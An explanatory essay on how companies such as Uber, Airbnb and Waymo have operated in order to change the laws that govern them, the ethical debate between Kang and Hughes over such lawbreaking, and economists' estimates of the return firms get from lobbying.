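Uber began as UberCab, an app for ordering limousines from registered drivers during their idle hours. The start-ups Lyft and Sidecar were the first to pay private drivers to carry passengers in their own cars, the service that later made Uber famous. Kang (2024) reports in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that Uber responded by lobbying cities to prosecute them, and that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber then launched a rival service, UberX, and adopted Lyft's view of the law. Between 2013 and 2014 it expanded from 60 cities to 250.

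Uber's campaign in Portland, Oregon, shows how the company dealt with a reluctant city. Uber gave away ice cream for a day, which gave it a list of likely supporters. In 2014 it opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. It then launched in the city without approval. More than 7,000 people signed its petition in four hours. Portland's mayor complained that Uber had "surrounded us".

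Uber's best-known early victory came in New York in the summer of 2015, after Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to cap its growth. Uber offered free rides to people attending a protest at City Hall and ran advertisements in which drivers described how the work had rescued them. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app that purported to show service under the cap, and users who pressed it consistently saw a 25-minute wait. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan in July.

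The victory lasted three years. On 8 August 2018 the city council voted 39 to 6 to freeze new registrations of ride-hailing vehicles for a year. *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that about 80,000 vehicles were then providing 17 million rides a month. Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018) called it the first such cap in a major American city. The city's taxi commission extended the freeze in 2019. Uber had many more riders in 2018 than in 2015, but size alone did not protect it from a cap. The cap probably passed in part because the council combined it with minimum pay for drivers. Uber had presented its drivers as the people a cap would hurt, but the growth in cars had since cut their incomes, and many had reason to want a limit.

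Miami-Dade County was more accommodating, though at first it required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and to pay a high minimum fare. Uber operated there anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers, and paid the drivers' fines. According to Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million, which comes to less than $400 for each of Uber's drivers. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it to leave. Uber emailed its customers, and he withdrew the bill within days. In May the county legalised both companies and also loosened many of its taxi rules.

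Four days after that decision was reported, Uber and Lyft lost a public vote in Austin, Texas, by 56% to 44%, and left the city. They had objected to its requirement that drivers give fingerprints for background checks, and had spent heavily on a campaign that warned residents not to let the city take Uber away. Three-quarters of Austin's residents commuted by car, so relatively few depended on the two firms, and smaller companies that accepted the rules replaced them. Kang cites surveys in which most residents reported little trouble without Uber and Lyft.

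Uber and Lyft then turned to the state legislature. In May 2017 Texas enacted a law that gave the state control of ride-hailing and did not require fingerprints, and both companies returned to Austin. It's hard to say whether Austin was a failure for Uber, because the company lost the city vote but got the rule it wanted a year later from state legislators, most of whom did not represent Austin.

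Uber kept some of its methods secret. In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed Greyball, software that identified officials who might be trying to enforce local rules and kept them from finding Uber's cars. In July 2022 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the Uber Files, based on more than 124,000 company documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, who had run Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, leaked the documents. They described private contacts with politicians, including Emmanuel Macron when he was France's economy minister, and a "kill switch" that cut off access to company data during raids by the authorities. Uber replied that it would not make excuses for past behaviour that did not fit its present values.

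By then Uber's main legal problem in America had shifted from whether it could operate to whether its drivers were employees. A 2019 California law made it much harder to treat them as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies put Proposition 22 on the state ballot to exempt themselves, offering drivers minimum earnings and some benefits in return, and spent more than $200 million on the campaign. About 59% of voters approved it in November 2020. A trial judge struck it down the next year, but an appeal court largely restored it, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in July 2024. The Supreme Court decided only whether the measure intruded on the legislature's power over compensation for injured workers, not whether it was good policy. In October 2025 California gave drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors, in a deal that also lowered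 the insurance Uber and Lyft had to carry.

### UberPop, a popular service that failed

Uber used similar tactics in the Netherlands and lost. Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019) reconstructed the campaign in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, using 322 newspaper articles and interviews with officials, taxi organisations, journalists and experts. Uber's Dutch director never gave them an interview, so they relied on the company's public statements for its side of the story.

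Uber arrived in Amsterdam in late 2012 with UberBlack, which used licensed drivers and charged about 20% more than a taxi. The service broke a few rules, such as the one on printed receipts, but the transport ministry was willing to tolerate it and the national taxi association liked some of its innovations. Relations collapsed in July 2014, when Uber launched UberPop, a cheaper service that let unlicensed drivers use their own cars.

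The ministry, the city and the taxi organisations said from the first day that UberPop was illegal. Uber called it "ridesharing" and argued that this was a new category that the taxi law of 2000 did not clearly cover. It also argued that the law, which predated the iPhone, was out of date. The first argument failed in court in December 2014, but the second was more successful, and a senior official at the economics ministry used Uber as an example in a speech about regulation that lagged behind technology.

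Meanwhile the ministry stepped up enforcement. Uber paid its drivers' fines, as it had in Miami, but it could not spare them the risk of a criminal record. The authorities raided its Amsterdam offices in March 2015. An airline, a bank and a credit card company that had partnered with Uber backed away as the court case approached.

In May 2015 the government announced changes to the taxi law. It dropped the requirements for taximeters and printed receipts, but a taxi still had to be a dedicated vehicle with blue number plates and an on-board computer that recorded trips and driving hours. Private cars had neither. The taxi association was delighted, because its members had lost some expensive obligations and were still protected from competition by amateur drivers. Uber's campaign had helped to deregulate its competitors. Uber launched UberX with licensed drivers in September and closed UberPop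 in November.

UberPop had many satisfied users. Journalists who tried it praised the price and quality, and more than 16,000 people signed a petition to the responsible minister. Pelzer and colleagues conclude that Uber could not turn this popularity into a change in well-established law, partly because its strategies conflicted. Uber was asking the ministry for a new law while openly breaking the existing one, and Hughes quotes their finding that the ministry would not treat Uber as a legitimate partner in drafting new rules as long as UberPop kept running.

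Uber also had a weaker case against Dutch taxi law than against American medallions. The Netherlands had opened its taxi market in 2000, and anyone who passed the exam and met the other conditions could get a permit. Around 80% of taxi revenue came from contracts, such as transport for elderly people, so fewer people had the daily frustrations with taxis that Uber exploited elsewhere.

### Airbnb and the people next door

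Airbnb, the website for renting out homes to travellers, faced rules that reserved short stays for hotels or limited them in residential areas. In 2014 it won a law in San Francisco, its home city, that legalised many short stays. Opponents responded with Proposition F, a November 2015 ballot measure to tighten the limits. Airbnb spent $8.4 million against it, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Its side bought over 120 times as much television advertising time as the measure's supporters. The advertisements featured residents who needed the income, including a woman supporting her elderly parents and a parent paying for childcare. Voters rejected the measure by about ten percentage points.

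Airbnb then announced clubs of hosts and guests in 100 cities, later more than 200, to campaign on local rules. *Collective institutional work* (Boon, Spruit and Frenken, 2019), a study of Airbnb in Amsterdam, London and New York, found that users and non-users made most of the efforts to change rules and attitudes. The company itself mainly tried to create new rules and put less effort into disrupting old ones.

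The effects on non-users mattered a great deal. A bad Uber ride mostly affects the passenger, but an Airbnb flat affects neighbours who live with the noise and tenants who might otherwise have rented it. Hughes cites an estimate that by 2016 Airbnb may have cancelled out between half and three-quarters of a year's new housing supply in New York. Airbnb's users had little reason to notice this effect, and a petition among them could not measure it.

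San Francisco soon took back part of what Airbnb had won by making platforms responsible, in 2016, for listing only registered hosts. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017 and agreed to help enforce the rule. New York went further with Local Law 18, which became law in January 2022 and took effect in practice when the city began enforcing it in September 2023. Hosts must register with the city, and platforms may not process payment for a short stay in a home that should be registered and isn't. New York already prohibited most rentals of whole flats for under 30 days, but inspectors had to find them one at a time, in large buildings and from listings that gave no exact address. Local Law 18 let them rely on Airbnb's payment system. The company sued in June 2023 and lost that August, and most of its short-stay listings in the city disappeared. It has since backed a bill to loosen the rules for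 one- and two-family houses.

### What separated wins from losses

Nobody has drawn a random sample of companies that bet on changing a law. The well-known cases involve companies that grew big enough to fight over the law, while start-ups that closed after their first letter from a city left little trace. Comparing the known cases can suggest explanations, but it can't give a success rate.

The experience of the electric scooter companies Bird and Lime is evidence against the idea that growth is enough to change the law. They spread to 125 cities and passed ten million rides within about a year. When Santa Monica moved to regulate them, they switched off their scooters for a time and asked riders to email officials and rally at City Hall, much as Uber had done, but it didn't work. Kang points out that scooters blocked pavements, so people who never rode one had reason to dislike them. Scooters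 also had no hated incumbent to replace and no large workforce whose jobs were at stake.

Spending heavily didn't guarantee a win either. ResponsibleOhio, a group that wanted to legalise marijuana and give its own backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, spent more than $20 million on a ballot measure in 2015 and lost. This loss and the one in Austin suggest that a public vote is risky when the public has an easy alternative or can see that the measure would give its sponsors a special privilege. Proposition 22 is a counterexample, because it passed even though its sponsors had written an exemption for themselves, but they also offered drivers something in return and warned customers of higher prices.

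The clearest difference between the companies' wins and losses is in who had to concede. Uber did well against city councils and state officials who had to answer to its riders, and against taxi rules that few residents would have defended. It did badly in the Netherlands, where a national ministry and a court had to agree and drivers faced personal penalties. Uber had been able to appeal to a friendlier state legislature in Austin, but it had no such option for UberPop in the Netherlands. Airbnb kept its hosts in business for years while cities pursued them individually, but it lost in New York when the city held the platform itself responsible for illegal bookings.

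Even large victories were often partial. In a 2018 study of Uber that Kang cites, Ruth Berins Collier and colleagues found that American governments generally gave way on market entry and prices, while Uber accepted some rules on safety and consumer protection. Taxi owners took much of the loss. A New York taxi medallion cost over $1 million in 2013 and less than $200,000 by 2016.

### Robotaxis and the return of asking first

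Google's self-driving cars were one of Barry and Pollman's original examples. In 2014 only four states and the District of Columbia had laws specific to driverless vehicles, and Google knew it would have to persuade other states. The project became Waymo, which now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

Uber tried its older method of launching without permission on self-driving cars, and it failed within days. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state permit that other companies had obtained, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California's motor vehicle department cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The 16 registered test cars were much easier for the state to find than the thousands of drivers Uber had when it fought the taxi rules.

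Waymo has mostly sought permission first. In August 2025 New York City allowed it to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn with a trained specialist at the wheel. State law prevented Waymo from removing the specialist, and the company was lobbying to change that law. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

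This still fits the definition of regulatory entrepreneurship, since Waymo is investing in a market it cannot fully enter unless the law changes. But Waymo cannot use the same sequence of tactics in New York. New Yorkers can't grow attached to a driverless service they have not been allowed to use, and taxi and Uber drivers, who are among those with most to lose, already know how to organise. Waymo has to rely on its record in other cities, and a serious accident in one of them could damage its case everywhere.

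### Is it wrong to break a rule in order to change it?

Hughes argues that in a democracy this way of doing business is presumptively unethical. Every company expects others not to steal from its bank account or its offices. Most of the rights it relies on come from law, and some, such as rights to shares, could not exist without law. In Hughes's view, business regulations belong to the same system because they set the terms on which owners may use their property to compete. A hotel owner has a legal right to face only lawful competitors, and someone who runs an illegal hotel next door violates that right. A company that violates such rights while expecting others to respect its own property demands a protection it denies to them.

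He makes an exception for laws that no reasonable person could think just, such as racial segregation. For disputed laws, he thinks a company must obey if it relies on large or complex property rights, if well-informed people could reasonably consider the law just, and if the company can get a hearing through the political process. That process doesn't have to be fair to everyone. A poor citizen whom officials ignore might be justified in breaking an unjust rule to undermine it, but a corporation with lobbyists would not be.

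Hughes's strongest example is a city that bans short-term rentals. Suppose 90% of residents support the ban, but the other 10% think it foolish and discreetly rent out flats. The city could stop them only by intrusive surveillance, so the ban goes unenforced even though nobody has repealed it or persuaded the majority to drop it.

Kang replies that lawbreaking can give the public a say it would otherwise lack. Before Uber, few people knew how their city regulated taxis, and they could not have judged a service they had never tried. If Uber had obeyed San Francisco's order to stop, officials and taxi companies might have settled the matter without the public. Because Uber kept operating, people could try the service, and politicians had to decide in public whether the old rules still made sense. Kang draws on Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, who argued that squatters and civil rights protesters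 had exposed flaws in property law by breaking it. He grants that Uber was a rich company pursuing profit and lacked the protesters' moral purpose, but he thinks its conduct still produced useful information.

He also denies that this is a general defence of such companies. The public can try a service and decide against it, as it did with scooters and, in New York, with Airbnb. The argument also applies only where elected governments regulate, because a private plaintiff has no reason to care what the public thinks.

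Uber's record weakens Kang's argument. If operating without permission amounts to a referendum, the company should accept the result, but after Uber and Lyft lost in Austin, they got the state to overrule the city. Kang mentions this only in a footnote. Greyball is even harder to defend on his terms, because it kept information from the officials who were supposed to decide. The campaigns could also mislead people, as the button predicting 25-minute waits may have done, and they mostly reached people who used the service. Barry and Pollman give the example of a town that relaxes its pollution rules to please a local company while the river carries the waste to other towns. Popular support within the town would be poor evidence that the change was good.

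One problem with Hughes's test is that almost any rule has some reasonable defender, including the medallion system, which cities introduced during the Depression partly to protect drivers' incomes. The test therefore protects many rules that survive mainly because nobody has looked at them. It also depends on whether a company could have got a hearing without breaking the law. In Philadelphia, where Uber operated illegally until the law changed in 2016, Hughes takes its success with the state legislature that year as evidence that legislators would have listened earlier. But by then Uber had been carrying local riders for two years, and their support may have been why legislators listened. He answers that Uber already had well-connected lobbyists in 2014, but this shows only that it could have got a meeting, not that legislators would have changed the law.

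Kang and Hughes disagree less about a company's first months than it might seem. Kang mainly defends companies that start while the law is uncertain, and Hughes accepts that Uber may have been entitled to begin in Philadelphia while it had a good-faith argument that the taxi code did not apply. Hughes objects to what Uber did after a court ruled against it. Uber could then no longer claim to be testing an unclear rule, so to defend its later conduct Kang has to rely on the value of letting the public keep using an illegal service until politicians respond.

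An authorized pilot program could provide much of the same information without lawbreaking. In 2015, probably because of Uber's lobbying, the Dutch parliament voted to allow local experiments exempt from the usual taxi rules. By February 2019, according to Pelzer and colleagues, no municipality had set one up with UberPop.

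## What does a firm get for a dollar spent on lobbying?

The return on lobbying is the benefit it causes divided by its cost, so estimating it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the firm had not lobbied. Likewise, nobody can say what Uber and its allies got back per dollar spent on Proposition 22, because that depends on how California would have treated their drivers if the measure had failed.

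The cost of lobbying is easier to measure than the benefit. Since the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby the US federal government have had to report what they spend, and the total has been $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year for much of the time since. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) point out that a firm may want a single clause in a long rule, or may want nothing to change, in which case its success leaves no trace in the law. Economists have therefore concentrated on monetary benefits, such as tax savings and grants.

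### The tax holiday and the $220 figure

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying concerns a 2004 tax break. At the time, US companies paid tax of up to 35% on foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily cut that rate to at most 5.25%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used audited company accounts to calculate the savings, and found that firms lobbying for the provision received more than $220 for every $1 they spent. According to *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), a blog post that quotes the study, 93 firms spent a total of $282.7 million and saved $62.5 billion. The drug company Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

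The arithmetic is right, but $220 is the return to lobbying only if lobbying raised the holiday's chance of passing from zero to 100 percent. The history makes that unlikely. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began charging tariffs to force its repeal. Repeal would save the US Treasury about $50 billion, an election was coming, and Congress was looking for a way to return the money to business. Congress was probably going to pass some corporate tax cut, and the lobbyists were competing over which one.

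If we assume that the lobbying raised the holiday's chance of passing by two percentage points, its expected benefit would be 2% of $62.5 billion, or $1.25 billion. Dividing that by the $283 million spent on lobbying gives an expected return of about $4.40 per dollar. With an assumed gain of 20 points, the return would be about $44 per dollar, and with half a point the firms would have done little better than break even. The accounts that Alexander and colleagues used are consistent with all three assumptions, because they record what firms saved but don't show what Congress would have done without the lobbying.

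The $220 figure also reflects a selection effect. Firms with more to gain are more likely to lobby, so some of their gains are wrongly credited to lobbying. Companies with the largest profits abroad had the strongest reason to lobby for the tax holiday, but they would have saved the most even if others had done the lobbying, because the low rate was also open to companies that hadn't lobbied. If Eli Lilly had not lobbied, the rest of its coalition of more than fifty multinationals might well have won the same law, and Eli Lilly would have saved its $2 billion without spending anything on lobbying.

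Another problem is that the study chose a successful campaign. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that formed a coalition to seek a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up in March 2012, when they saw that Congress had little interest that year. The average return over both campaigns would still be enormous because the second cost so little, but the average over every tax break that companies have sought might not be. The University of Kansas announced the result under the headline *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009). Stephen Mazza, who co-wrote the study, was more careful and told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knew whether such a return was normal.

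Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, studied the same tax holiday with a better method. They took 511 politically active American firms with foreign operations and used an instrumental variable, which should affect a firm's tax savings only by changing how much it lobbies. Their variable was the ideology of the member of Congress who had previously received the most money from the firm. Conservatives tend to favour lower taxes, so a firm with a conservative ally should need to lobby less. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million of tax savings. The figure was $7.21 million when they used the level of spending instead of the increase.

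Even these figures may be too high. Chen and colleagues say their method gives an upper bound because it doesn't account for what firms spent in earlier years. Their instrument is also a weak predictor of increases in lobbying. It scored 2.79 on a standard test, below the recommended minimum of 8.94, although it passed easily for levels of spending. Without the instrument, the estimate for levels was $21.6 million per $1 million spent on lobbying, so using it cut the estimate by about two-thirds.

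Using an instrument does not solve the problem that the law was open to every firm. Lobbying could hardly lower a firm's tax bill except by helping to pass a tax holiday that its rivals could use too. Chen and colleagues find that firms that lobbied more also brought more money home, but one explanation is that firms with conservative allies differ in other ways, such as how much money they had abroad to begin with. The study is good evidence that $220 is far too high, but weaker evidence that $7 or $32 is right.

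### The average dollar and the next one

A firm deciding whether to spend more on lobbying needs to know what one more dollar would return, which can differ greatly from the average return on its past lobbying.

In the estimates for the tax holiday, the return on the next dollar of lobbying is always a third of the average return. Because a few firms spent far more than the rest, Chen and colleagues used the cube root of each firm's spending. With the cube root, eight times the spending predicts only twice the savings. If the median firm spends x million dollars on lobbying, its predicted saving is 7.21 × x^(1/3) million dollars. The average return is that amount divided by x, and the return on the next dollar is the slope of the curve.

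| Lobbying | Predicted tax saving | Average return per dollar | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $3.3 million | $33.50 | $11.20 |
| $1 million | $7.2 million | $7.21 | $2.40 |
| $3.7 million | $11.2 million | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| $8 million | $14.4 million | $1.80 | $0.60 |

On this curve, a firm that spent $8 million would come out well ahead overall but lose money on its last few million. The researchers chose the cube root to handle skewed data, so the table does not prove that returns fall this quickly. It does show that a firm can earn a high average return and still have no reason to spend another dollar.

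Universities provide a cleaner test than the tax holiday. Congress used to write "earmarks" into its spending bills, giving money to particular projects at particular universities without the usual scientific review. The practice began in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists to find money for a nutrition centre, and the lobbyists realised they could sell the same service elsewhere. Earmarks for universities grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. Each earmark has a dollar amount and a named recipient, so universities can't free-ride on each other's lobbying as firms could with the tax holiday. Most universities also cannot legally donate to candidates, so lobbying is nearly their only political tool.

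*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) compares universities' lobbying with the earmarks they won in the late 1990s. To isolate the effect of lobbying, it uses the overhead rate, the share of a grant that a university may keep for its general costs, as an instrument. A higher rate gives a university more reason to lobby, but Congress has no obvious reason to consider the rate when awarding earmarks. If a university's representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, which helps write spending bills, 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmarks. With a senator on the equivalent Senate committee, it brought 3.5% more. Universities with neither gained little or nothing from lobbying.

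Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) reported that each extra dollar of lobbying was associated with $1.56 of earmarks for universities not represented by a committee member and more than $4.50 for those that were. The $1.56 figure is uncertain because many of the estimates behind it were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A university also has to spend an earmark on its designated project, so $4.50 of earmarks is worth less to it than $4.50 in cash.

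The earlier draft of the study, a working paper of the same title, gave larger numbers because it emphasised averages. In it, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002) put the average return per dollar at $11 to $17 for universities with a senator on the committee and $20 to $36 for those with a House member. They could not rule out that these universities had already stopped at the sensible point, where another dollar of lobbying would bring in just a dollar. An invented example shows how the average return can be high while the return on additional spending is much lower. A university that spends $100,000 and wins $1.5 million has an average return of $15 per dollar. If 10% more lobbying brings 3.5% more earmarks, the next $10,000 brings $52,500, or $5.25 per dollar, and the figure keeps falling as the university spends more. In the draft, de Figueiredo and Silverman could not explain why most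 universities with a well-placed legislator didn't lobby at all.

Cities get a lower return on lobbying than universities do. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a study by Rebecca Goldstein and Hye Young You of American cities with more than 25,000 people between 1999 and 2012. A dollar of lobbying returned about $1.02 in earmarks and $0.47 in grants from the 2009 economic recovery programme. The study did not count other federal money, so the full return was probably higher. It used a city's distance from Washington as an instrument for lobbying, but distance may also affect funding in other ways.

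### Energy bills, tax rates and sales

Earmarks are small and specific, but firms usually want changes in general laws, on which several industries may want different things. The economist Karam Kang studied this kind of competition in a 2016 article on the energy industry. She used software to break 445 bills from the 2007–2008 Congress into 538 policy proposals, then matched each proposal with the coalitions that had lobbied on it: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Tracking proposals instead of bills matters because Congress often passes a provision from a failed bill as part of another bill.

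Congress enacted 8% of the proposals overall, 1% of those on which nobody lobbied, and 24% of those on which at least two coalitions lobbied. The difference is mostly due to selection, since coalitions don't spend money on proposals with little chance of passing. When Kang modelled the coalitions' choices and simulated a Congress without lobbying, the chance of enactment changed by only 0.021 to 0.415 percentage points.

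Yet the returns were still high, ranging on average from 137% for renewables to 152% for oil and gas, because Kang estimated the average proposal to be worth more than $500 million. At a value of $500 million, shifting the odds by a tenth of a percentage point in a coalition's favor is worth $500,000, so a coalition that spent $200,000 to do it would come out $300,000 ahead. The tax-holiday calculation used the same logic, but with an assumed change in the odds instead of an estimated one. Bombardini and Trebbi think that the tiny effects and the very high value per policy may each be signs that the model misdescribes how Congress works. Opposition between lobbyists doesn't fully explain the small effects, because only about 40% of the spending cancelled out and the effect was small even where nobody opposed a proposal.

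Other studies use company accounts rather than legislation. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) examined all American firms with public financial statements and found that those that lobbied more in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. For the average firm that lobbied, spending 1% more on lobbying went with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This cannot hold for large increases, because spending 10% more would then cut a firm's rate by 5 to 16 points, and a few such increases would eliminate its tax bill. The lobbying came before the lower rates, which supports the idea that it caused them, but a firm might also lobby more just as it makes investments that qualify for a tax break it already has.

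The largest claims come from *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (Huneeus and Kim, 2018), which matched lobbying reports to all publicly traded American firms from 1999 onwards and estimated that 10% more lobbying raises a firm's revenue by 3%. At that rate, a hypothetical firm with sales of $1 billion and a lobbying budget of $1 million would gain $30 million in sales by spending another $100,000 on lobbying, or $300 per extra dollar. If a tenth of those sales were profit, the firm would earn $30 per extra dollar, close to the higher estimate for the tax holiday.

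The instrument is based on membership of congressional committees. When a politician from the area around a firm's headquarters joins a committee that handles the firm's issues, lobbying becomes more valuable to the firm for reasons outside its control. The weak point is that a well-placed local politician may help nearby firms whether or not they lobby, and the method would count that help as an effect of lobbying.

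The corrected estimate is also odd because it was about ten times the simple one. If big firms lobby simply because they are big, correcting for this should shrink the estimated effect, as it did for the tax holiday. Firms in trouble may also lobby harder, which would hide part of the benefit in the raw data, or the instrument may mainly pick up firms that benefit unusually well from lobbying. In the second case, 3% would overstate what an ordinary firm could expect.

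The selection effect is an even bigger problem for estimates based on federal contracts. A company that makes fighter aircraft has one main customer, the federal government, and would both lobby it and win contracts from it even if the lobbying achieved nothing. Dividing the company's contracts by its lobbying spending would therefore give a high ratio whether or not the lobbying helped.

### What investors think lobbying is worth

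Share prices partly get around these problems, because investors try to value everything a firm gains, including favours that never appear in a statute. But it is hard to find an event that changes only the value of lobbying. Alexander Borisov, Eitan Goldman and Nandini Gupta used the scandal around Jack Abramoff, a Washington lobbyist whose corrupt dealings with politicians became national news in 2006. Bombardini and Trebbi cite their study as finding that companies that lobbied lost value around that time. This suggests that investors had thought lobbying was worth something. It doesn't show how much of that value came from ordinary persuasion, because a bribery scandal threatens corrupt arrangements most, and investors may also have feared bad publicity or an investigation.

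Campaign donations look less valuable by the same test. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004) reasoned that if donations bring large returns, new limits on them should hurt the share prices of firms that give heavily. As self-described "good liberal Democrats," they expected to find this, but the share prices did not show the expected drop. However, donations are a small part of corporate political spending, and firms can still lobby when donations are restricted.

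### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

These estimates don't show what the money buys. Lobbyists say they supply expertise to busy legislators, while critics say lobbyists sell access to their friends in government. The difference matters to a firm with a good technical argument and no connections in Washington.

In a 2012 article, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen tested how much connections are worth to "revolving door" lobbyists, who used to work for a politician. They studied what happened to former Senate aides when the senator each had worked for left office. The aide lost a connection but still knew as much about subjects such as health care or tax law. Compared with lobbyists whose senators remained, these aides' revenue from clients fell by 24% and stayed down. The fall was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee such as Finance or Appropriations,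 and statistically insignificant when the senator had not. Former aides to members of the House of Representatives saw no significant fall, which Bombardini and Trebbi find surprising.

This is one of the clearest results in the field, but it assumes that the timing of a senator's exit is unrelated to the lobbyist's prospects. Senators may retire because their party is about to lose power, which would hurt the lobbyist anyway. The 24% also measures the drop in what clients paid rather than in the value they received, and clients could be overpaying for introductions that achieve little.

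Marianne Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi compared the value of lobbyists' connections and expertise in a 2014 article that covered about 37,000 lobbyists. If a senator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who sells access to the senator should switch to defence. They found that lobbyists do tend to follow their politicians to new subjects. If clients were paying mainly for knowledge, specialists should also earn a larger premium when their subject becomes more important in Congress, but the study found no such increase.

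Expertise still had some value. Specialists were more evenly spread between the parties than other lobbyists in contact with politicians, which suggests that politicians will listen to an opponent who knows the subject. Another review, *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), treats the question as open. It mentions work on American states in which a model based on expertise predicted well how much groups lobbied and whom they approached, though that work did not measure expertise directly.

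Access and information may also be harder to separate than people in this debate assume. Alexander Hirsch and colleagues studied 219 lobbyists for foreign interests, who must disclose which members of Congress they contact. These lobbyists mostly approached politicians who shared their views, but they brought fewer clients to the politicians they were closest to. One explanation is that they act as gatekeepers. A politician trusts a former aide turned lobbyist not to waste her time, and the lobbyist protects that trust by turning away clients with weak cases. On this account, the client pays for a connection that is valuable because it makes the client's information credible.

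The balance probably varies with the political system. In Canada, where disciplined parties leave individual politicians with less power, a study by Ross Hickey found that only 6% of lobbyists followed a minister to a new post. Companies can also gain influence in ways that lobbying reports don't show. When Silvio Berlusconi was Italy's prime minister, companies in heavily regulated industries moved advertising to his family's television channels, then moved it away when he was out of office. In the United States, Bertrand and others found that a charity's comments to federal agencies about proposed rules became more similar to a company's soon after the company had given it money.

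### Why firms don't spend more

If lobbying were as profitable as some of these studies imply, firms should spend more on it until the returns fell to ordinary levels. The economist Gordon Tullock noticed in 1972 that they don't. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up the puzzle in a 2003 article, "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" In 2000 American agriculture received $22 billion in subsidies, while its political action committees, the funds through which companies and trade associations donate to candidates, gave less than $3.7 million. That is about $6,000 of subsidy for every dollar donated. Legal limits on donations were not holding firms back, since few donors reached them.

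The $6,000 return is so high partly because it counts only campaign contributions, which are a small part of the cost. According to De Figueiredo and Richter, interest groups spend roughly five times as much on lobbying as on campaign contributions. If agriculture followed that pattern, counting both would reduce the return to about $1,000 per dollar. That is still implausibly high, so something else must be missing.

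In 2011, Bombardini and Trebbi argued that this calculation leaves out votes. An industry with many workers in a district can threaten a politician at the next election, so it doesn't need to donate much. In their data, an industry's donations peaked in districts where it employed around 18,000 people and were lower where it employed few or very many. They estimated that a politician has to spend $200 to $400 on campaigning to win one more vote. About four million American voters were farmers or had ties to agriculture, so at $400 each their votes were worth $1.6 billion. Adding that to the donations lowers the return to about $13.70 per dollar. This assumes that all four million would vote on farm policy. If many would not, the return is higher.

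Votes can't explain everything, because many firms that spend little on politics also employ few people. Some may be deterred by the upfront cost of setting up an office in Washington and learning whom to call. Others may have already reached the point where another dollar isn't worth spending. Politicians may also limit the favours they grant. Huneeus and Kim suggest that a politician would rather take modest support from many firms than depend on one, because voters more easily notice a large favour to a single firm.

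The simplest explanation is that lobbying usually fails. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues picked at random from those on which lobbyists were active between 1999 and 2001. Their 2009 book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found that the status quo survived most of these campaigns. The study's main strength is its random sample, which includes failed campaigns that a study of famous victories would miss. More than nine in ten of the energy proposals Kang studied also failed. If most of a firm's campaigns fail, the return on its whole lobbying budget is much lower than the return on a campaign that succeeded.

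On many issues where the status quo survived, though, one side had lobbied to keep it and won. That side gained a real benefit, but it can't be measured directly because nobody can observe the law that would have passed. The same finding therefore implies a poor return for firms that want change and possibly an excellent one for firms that don't. In their fights with Tesla, car dealers in most states only had to keep an existing statute in place, while Tesla had to persuade a legislature to act. A new technology firm is more often in Tesla's position, so it should expect to do worse than the averages, which include firms like the dealers.

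### What economists still don't know

Bombardini and Trebbi warn at the start of their review that it does not settle whether lobbying is good or bad. Researchers can sometimes measure whether lobbying helps a proposal pass, but they know much less about how it affects which proposals politicians put forward. Even a good estimate of a firm's return does not show whether the public gained or lost. Lobbying by cities, for instance, may correct an injustice. Goldstein and You found that cities lobbied the federal government when a state government run by the other party had left them short of money.

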